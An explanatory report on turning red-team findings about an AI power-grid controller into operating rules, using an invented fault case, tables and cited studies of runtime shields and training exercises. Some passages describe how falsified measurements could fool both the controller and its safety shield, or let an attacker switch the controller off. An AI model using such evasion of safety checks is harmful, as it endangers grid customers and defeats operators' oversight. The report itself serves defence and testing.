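A red-team finding protects the grid only once someone changes the controller, its limits or the way staff work with it. In an entirely invented example, the Eastmoor Assistant recommends switching and redispatch to a dispatcher every five minutes. The red team reports that version 4 mishandles the loss of one line, L7, when demand is high. The assistant recommends splitting a busbar, which relieves one overloaded line but pushes another, L9, over its limit for more than 15 minutes.

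### Reproducing the failure

An engineer from outside the red team first reruns the saved case with the same software, data and random seed. If the failure doesn't recur, the record is incomplete and it is too early to write a rule. If the failure recurs, the engineer changes one condition at a time, starting with demand, and does 20 runs on different days at each demand level. The engineer then repeats the runs with no controller, and again with an optimiser that has true grid data.

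| Demand when L7 is lost | Harmful runs, assistant | Harmful runs, no action | Harmful runs, optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MW | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 850 MW | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 900 MW | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 950 MW | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1,000 MW | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

At 900 and 950 MW, a safe action nearly always exists, yet following the assistant is worse than doing nothing, so the controller is clearly at fault. At 1,000 MW even the optimiser usually fails, so most of those cases are for the network planners to address.

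Twenty clean runs at 800 MW are weak evidence because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Another 300 clean runs would bring that bound below 1% and make 800 MW a defensible limit. If demand readings can be 2% too low, a true 800 MW may appear as 784 MW, so the rule should apply from a reading of 780 MW.

### Judging the consequence

Idaho's 2025 white paper ranks AI applications by nine criteria, which an operator can also apply to a single finding. Stewart and colleagues consider the ability to serve customers, safety, equipment, privacy, loss of critical data, cost, reliability statistics, reputation, and how hard it becomes for staff to reason about the system. Five of them matter most for L7:

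| Criterion | Judgement for the L7 finding |
|---|---|
| Ability to serve customers | If protection disconnects L9, 40 MW of customers lose power for about two hours |
| Safety | No direct danger, but some customers depend on powered medical equipment |
| Equipment | One overload does little damage, but repeated ones require an inspection |
| Reliability statistics | A noticeable increase in the year's average outage time |
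| Ability to reason about the system | Poor, because the recommendation visibly fixes one overload while causing another |

Stewart and colleagues rate consequences on a colour scale from green to red. Averaging the ratings across criteria could hide one severe consequence, so the overall rating should probably be the worst one.

The operator also needs to know how often the conditions occur. If L7 is out of service for 60 hours a year and demand is high for 15% of them, the fault could occur by accident in about nine hours a year. That low figure is reassuring only about accidental faults, because an attacker would wait for those hours.

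Requiring a dispatcher's approval doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose six dispatchers each saw the bad recommendation four times during the full-loop test and together accepted it 10 times out of 24. Their review would then have stopped only 14 of the 24 mistakes, a little more than half.

Stewart and colleagues rank the consequences of going without an AI tool as well as those of its failure. In their examples, the failure of autonomous grid control ranks in the highest category and going without it ranks as moderate, which favours suspending such a controller when in doubt. A failure in fault location ranks as moderate to high, but going without AI-driven fault detection ranks as high because outages may spread and repairs take longer. A utility that automatically turned off every tool with a known weakness could therefore make its customers worse off.

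### Retrain, restrict or accept

Retraining could remove the fault, but it takes weeks and may change how the assistant behaves in other situations. Adversarial training made some controllers perform better on quiet days and another perform worse, so the retrained assistant, version 5, would need its own full test.

That test can include what Stewart and colleagues call shadow mode, in which the AI runs alongside the staff for some months without influencing the grid. They give 99% correct recommendations as an example of a result that could justify more automation. At one recommendation every five minutes, that still allows about three wrong ones a day. A three-month trial would also include only about two hours with L7 out at high demand, and possibly none. Shadow mode is good for finding everyday mistakes, but the operator still has to simulate the rare conditions.

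A restriction takes effect within days. If the assistant saves £400 an hour, suspending it for nine hours a year costs only £3,600. The decision would be harder if the fault affected every winter evening.

Accepting a risk makes sense when the harm is small or the alternatives are worse. Someone with the authority to accept it should sign the decision, give the reason and set an expiry date, because staff tend to forget risks that nobody has to review. Stewart and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, AI vendor, utility or operator is liable when an AI-enabled device causes a grid event. A signed record won't settle liability, but it does show who knew about the risk and when.

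For L7, the operator restricts version 4 immediately and starts work on version 5.

### The procedure entry

A dispatcher should be able to follow the rule at 3 a.m. without having read the red-team report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applies to | Eastmoor Assistant, version 4 |
| Trigger | L7 is out of service for any reason, and either of two separate metering systems shows regional demand of 780 MW or more |
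| Automatic action | The software hides the assistant's recommendations for the region and tells the dispatcher why |
| Dispatcher's action | Within five minutes, open the prepared plan for losing L7, check it against the present layout and carry it out |
| If the software doesn't hide them | Turn the assistant off with the manual switch and call the shift manager |
| Responsible person | The dispatcher on duty acts. The shift manager confirms the suspension. The head of control engineering owns the rule. |
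| Resuming the same day | L7 is back in service, or both meters have shown less than 750 MW for 30 minutes. The shift manager turns the assistant back on. |
| Condition for return to unrestricted service | A new version completes 300 varied runs with L7 lost between 780 and 950 MW, and causes no harm in any run where the optimiser finds a safe action. It also passes the general retest. The head of control engineering signs. |
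| Expiry | If no version has passed within six months, the operator suspends the assistant completely |

The gap between 780 and 750 MW keeps the assistant from turning on and off repeatedly when demand hovers around the limit. The second metering system makes the rule harder to defeat, because an attacker who lowers one demand reading can't prevent the suspension. The expiry date puts pressure on the people who want to use the assistant, who are also best placed to get it fixed.

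### Limits on actions and checks on inputs

The L7 rule deals with one known weakness. Findings can also justify general protection against failures that the red team didn't find.

The simplest operating limit caps the controller's actions, for example at one busbar split at a time or two switching actions an hour. Ordinary software can enforce this by counting the controller's commands, so falsified measurements can't defeat it. A tight limit may also block the unusual action that would save the grid, so testers should replay past emergencies with the limit in place and see which actions it blocks.

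Plausibility checks flag readings that are out of range, frozen, late, inconsistent with their neighbours or changing too fast. Deciding how the controller should respond is the difficult part. If one reading fails, the controller may be able to use an estimate from the others. If many fail together, as they would when the operator loses contact with a group of wind farms, the controller should probably stop acting on those readings.

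If obviously false readings cause the controller to be suspended, an attacker who can send them could switch it off at will, perhaps just before disconnecting a line. A red team should therefore treat every automatic suspension as something an attacker can trigger, and test what the grid does afterwards.

Stewart and colleagues recommend checking the AI's output with a parallel model or a simple rule, and add that an operator can relax these checks as trust grows. Relaxing checks that guard against attacks seems unwise, because a year without an attack provides no evidence about how the controller behaves under one.

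### What a runtime shield does

A runtime shield is a program between the controller and the grid that predicts the effect of each proposed action and blocks the dangerous ones. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead, calculates the predicted loading *ρ̂* of each line *ℓ*, and applies this rule:

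if max over *ℓ* of *ρ̂*_ℓ ≤ 0.98, carry out the action; otherwise, do nothing

Malik compared three designs on the 14-bus grid, with a line out of service from the start of each run. Runs lasted up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours, and the figures are averages over 20 runs. In the two-level design, a high-level policy chooses a topology action and a separate layer checks it and carries it out.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
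|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled the survival of the ordinary policy. But the third row is weak evidence about shields, because the shield there blocked only one action in every four runs. The two-level policy probably accounts for most of that result. Malik doesn't report a test of that policy without the shield on the same lost lines, which would have shown how much the shield contributed.

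On a larger grid with 59 lines, every design survived all 200 steps with or without a shield, so survival can't distinguish between them. The results for peak loading were mixed. Adding the shield to the two-level policy lowered the peak from 98% to 87%, but the shield-only version had a higher peak (91%) than the ordinary policy without a shield (88%).

The 114% peak contradicts Malik's claim that the shield guarantees safety however good or bad the policy is. A shield can reject an action, but it can't remove an overload that already exists, and this one may even block actions that would reduce it. Suppose the loss of a line leaves a neighbour at 110%, and the controller proposes an action that would bring it down to 103%. That is still above the shield's 98% limit, so the shield blocks the action and does nothing, which leaves the line at 110%. A better rule would also allow any action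 that leaves the worst line less loaded than doing nothing would.

In tests without a forced line loss, a controller taking random actions behind the shield lasted 102 steps on average, while the learned policy lasted 164 without a shield, so the shield is no substitute for a good policy.

The study is a single-author preprint that still has placeholder text for its figures. In the main text, the shield responds to a blocked action by searching for the closest safe alternative, but in the appendix it does nothing. Shielding is a sound idea with support from other fields, but the study's numbers are too preliminary to use for setting a limit on a real grid.

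### When the shield has false data too

Malik's shield starts its simulation from the same observed state as the controller, so a false reading affects both. In the earlier example, a line at 105% of its limit appears to be at 94.5%. If the controller proposes an action that adds three percentage points to the line's loading, the shield predicts 97.5% and approves the action, which raises the true loading to 108%.

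The attacker can also make readings too high, so the shield rejects safe actions and the controller can't act when the grid needs it to. A wrong switch position may be worse, because the shield then simulates a grid with the wrong connections.

Separate sensors for the shield would help, as long as they use a different communication path. If installing them across the whole grid is too expensive, the operator could start with the readings that most often changed the controller's decisions in tests. Testers should falsify the controller's data alone, the shield's data alone, and both together. Comparing the results would show how much protection the separate sensors provide.

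Even with perfect data, a one-step shield that checks only line loadings misses voltage problems and fast instability, as the N-1 check does. It also has other gaps:

- An action may cause an overload 20 minutes later, after the shield has stopped looking.

- The controller may fail to act, and a shield that only reviews proposed actions has nothing to block.
- The controller may wear out equipment through hundreds of switching actions that are each acceptable.

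Malik acknowledges the problem of delayed overloads and suggests looking several steps ahead. That takes more computing time and makes the shield rely more on forecasts, which an attacker may also be able to falsify.

### Handing over to the fallback

Stewart and colleagues want every AI system on the grid to have a manual override and to return control to people or to conservative rules when its output is out of bounds or its confidence is low. Some utilities already run a "watchdog", a separate program that monitors the AI's input data and processing time and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

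Low confidence is a useful sign of accidental problems but a poor sign of attacks, because a controller can report high confidence in an answer based on false data. The fallback therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the controller's confidence, such as the watchdog, the L7 rule or a dispatcher's decision.

The handover can also cause problems. Suppose the plan for losing L7 assumes the normal grid layout, but the assistant has already split two busbars that afternoon. The plan's switching actions would then send power along different lines and may overload one. The operator should plan the fallback from the layouts the assistant leaves behind, which testers can collect by stopping simulated runs at random moments. Limiting the number of splits makes this easier because it leaves fewer unusual layouts to prepare for.

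Neighbouring control rooms should also know about the suspension. Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that decisions can become misaligned when some grid operators have AI assistance and others don't. Neighbouring operators who don't know the assistant is suspended could plan around its usual response to an overload.

### Alarms, takeovers and habits

A suspended assistant leaves the dispatcher to do its job, often in the middle of a disturbance. For L7, the dispatcher has 15 minutes before the overload counts as harm:

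| Task | Quiet shift | During an alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the suspension | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Understand the state of the grid | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Find and check the plan | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Carry out the switching | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | 11 minutes | 16 minutes |

These times are invented, but a training simulator can measure the real ones. The slowest takeover matters more than the average, since a rule that works for most dispatchers still fails when a slower one is on duty. If the slow cases take too long, the operator can put the plan on the screen automatically or apply the rule at a lower demand, so the overload develops more slowly.

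Protective measures can cause part of the alarm flood. A program that checks 100 readings every five minutes and wrongly rejects one in 1,000 produces about 29 false alarms a day. With one real problem a month, staff would see more than 860 false alarms for each real one. CISA and its partners warn that AI alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human mistakes. Grouping related alarms into a single message helps. Requiring two failed checks before the alarm sounds also helps, but it delays real alarms.

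A dispatcher who trusts the assistant too much may overlook what it missed and, as CISA and its partners warn, may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Regular shifts with the assistant turned off would keep those skills in use. To measure overreliance, trainers can slip a bad recommendation into a simulator session and record whether the dispatcher accepts it. They should also include unusual recommendations that are correct, or staff may learn to refuse anything surprising. Training for the L7 rule should also include a session in which the software fails to hide the recommendations.

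### What operators did in the PowerRange sessions

PowerRange, a training platform from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, combines a simulated grid with emulated computer networks and a control-room display. pv magazine's *New simulation platform lets energy operators train against realistic cyberattacks* reports that trainees in two pilot sessions struggled at first with the flow of information and unfamiliar tools, then gradually coordinated effective responses.

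The first session had 11 participants from German grid operators, and the second had 15 international specialists in grid cybersecurity. Each lasted one day. The trainees worked in separate rooms in three groups, covering computer systems, the control room and management. The trainers played attackers who had already planted devices in remote substations, so the sessions tested the response to an intrusion rather than its prevention.

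The attackers first scanned the network. The detection software flagged the scans in both sessions, but the computer group missed the alerts, probably because it had been sorting through many false alarms while setting up the software. The attackers then emailed a ransom demand to management. In the first session, management didn't pass the news on effectively, and the computer group kept treating the disruption as a technical fault. Communication was much better in the second session, after the organisers stressed its importance.

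Later the attackers falsified measurements and sent commands that opened breakers. The detection software had recorded where some of the attacks came from, so the trainees could have blocked those attacks, but they had difficulty using the software under stress and with a growing number of alerts. Once all three groups understood that they were under attack, their technical response worked well.

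A controller's suspension messages should go to security staff as well as the dispatcher, because several suspensions in an hour may be the first sign of an intrusion. The dispatcher also needs to know if the measurements are no longer trustworthy, so the L7 entry could include a phone call from security staff to the dispatcher.

The evidence is limited because the sessions involved 26 volunteers and no AI controller, and the Fraunhofer team didn't measure how much anyone learned. The trainees also expected an attack, and at first they were suspicious even of harmless faults. Staff at the Polish heat plant, who had no such warning, blamed a contractor. Reaction times in an announced exercise are therefore likely to be shorter than in a real attack.

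### What the rules require

As of late 2026, none of the main grid rules in Europe or North America clearly requires operators to red-team AI controllers.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be protected against poisoned data and deceptive inputs. It doesn't prescribe adversarial tests, whereas Article 55 explicitly requires them for general-purpose models with systemic risk. But it is hard to see how a supplier could show that a controller withstands hostile inputs without trying some, so Article 15 may well lead to red-teaming in practice.

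The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes safety components used in supplying electricity. An autonomous protection system would probably qualify, but an assistant that only reduces redispatch costs might not, depending on whether its failure could endanger people or property. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for this category to 2 December 2027.

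The EU's network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows requires risk assessments and security controls, and the most critical organisations must hold regular exercises. An operator could base an exercise on an attack on its controller, but the code has no separate test for AI.

NERC, North America's grid reliability body, sets critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards that are binding on the operators they cover. One of them, CIP-010, requires regular vulnerability assessments and control over configuration changes. The assessments look for weaknesses in computer systems and don't test whether a learned policy makes good decisions. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that monitor compliance, reminds operators in its *CMEP July 2026 Update Letter* (2026) that CIP-012-2 took effect on 1 July. This standard protects communications between control centres,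 which makes some measurements harder to falsify, but it doesn't cover the link from a substation's sensors to the control room.

Stewart and colleagues think the existing standards are not fully equipped for risks specific to AI. NERC is reviewing the CIP standards more generally. In its CIP Roadmap, it assesses emerging risks and gaps in current protections, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP February 2026 Update Letter* (2026). NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations and the joint guidance from CISA and its partners are both advisory. In the joint guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that operators test AI models continuously and include AI in their incident response plans.

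A utility can use its purchase contract to require more from a vendor than the law does. Before buying, it could ask for the attack model, the budgets and the failure rates, and for the right to run its own tests. Stewart and colleagues note that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed, so they may have to negotiate as a group.

### Who may see the findings

Dispatchers have to know the L7 rule, but the rule also tells an attacker which line to disconnect, and at what demand, to disable the assistant. It should therefore be available in the control room and not in a public manual. The operator can give each group what it needs to act:

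| Group | What it receives | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | The rule, the reason in one sentence, and training | The method that produced the attack |
| Control engineers and security staff | The full record, including saved cases | – |
| Vendor | Everything needed to reproduce the fault in its product | Details of the rest of the grid |
| Neighbouring operators | The conditions for suspension and the effect on shared lines | The controller's parameters |
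| Regulator | The consequence, the decision, and the full record on request | Routine copies of attack files |
| Public and researchers | The type of attack, its budget and anonymous failure rates | Line names, thresholds and dates |

The vendor's other customers may have the same fault on a different line if they run the same model, and only the vendor knows who they are. The contract should require the vendor to warn them within a set time. Binding rules on confidential grid data can restrict what the operator may share, so before the test begins, its lawyers should decide which categories of data it can share.

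### When to test again

Stewart and colleagues propose retraining or revalidating a model perhaps once a year, or after major changes to the system. A yearly date is a sensible maximum, but it is far too slow for a controller that gets new parameters every month. What changed should determine which tests to repeat:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model parameters, training data or reward | Replay all saved failures, then train a new attacker against the new version |
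| New action limit, input check or shield setting | Replay saved failures, including those the old setting stopped |
| New line, large solar farm or changed line limits | Search for dangerous line losses again and recalculate the best achievable results |
| New sensors, device firmware or state estimator | Repeat the tests with false, late and missing data, using the real device where possible |
| New screen layout or staffing | Full-loop exercise with dispatchers |
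| New attack method, or an incident elsewhere | A targeted test of the same weakness |
| A year since the last full exercise | Full exercise |

Small changes can add up even if none seems important enough for a retest. Stewart and colleagues suggest flagging incoming data that falls outside the range seen in training, and the same check works for the range covered by red-team tests. If the tests stopped at 1,000 MW and demand reaches 1,020 MW, the software can record that the assistant is running in untested conditions. After a storm changes the grid's layout, there may be no time for a retest, but the assistant should stay off until the engineers have at least replayed the saved failures.

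In one of Stewart and colleagues' examples, an autonomous controller learns from operators' feedback and gradually moves away from robust settings. The dispatchers who override version 4 after losing L7 are following a temporary rule, so the developers should mark those overrides before using them as training data.

Suppose version 5 is ready after four months. It completes all 300 runs for L7 without avoidable harm, but in the general retest it overloads a line after the loss of L3, which version 4 handled well. The operator can keep version 4 with the L7 rule, or install version 5 with a new rule for L3. If L3 is out of service at high demand for 200 hours a year and L7 for nine, version 4 is the better choice until the developers fix version 5. The six-month deadline still applies, so they have two months left.
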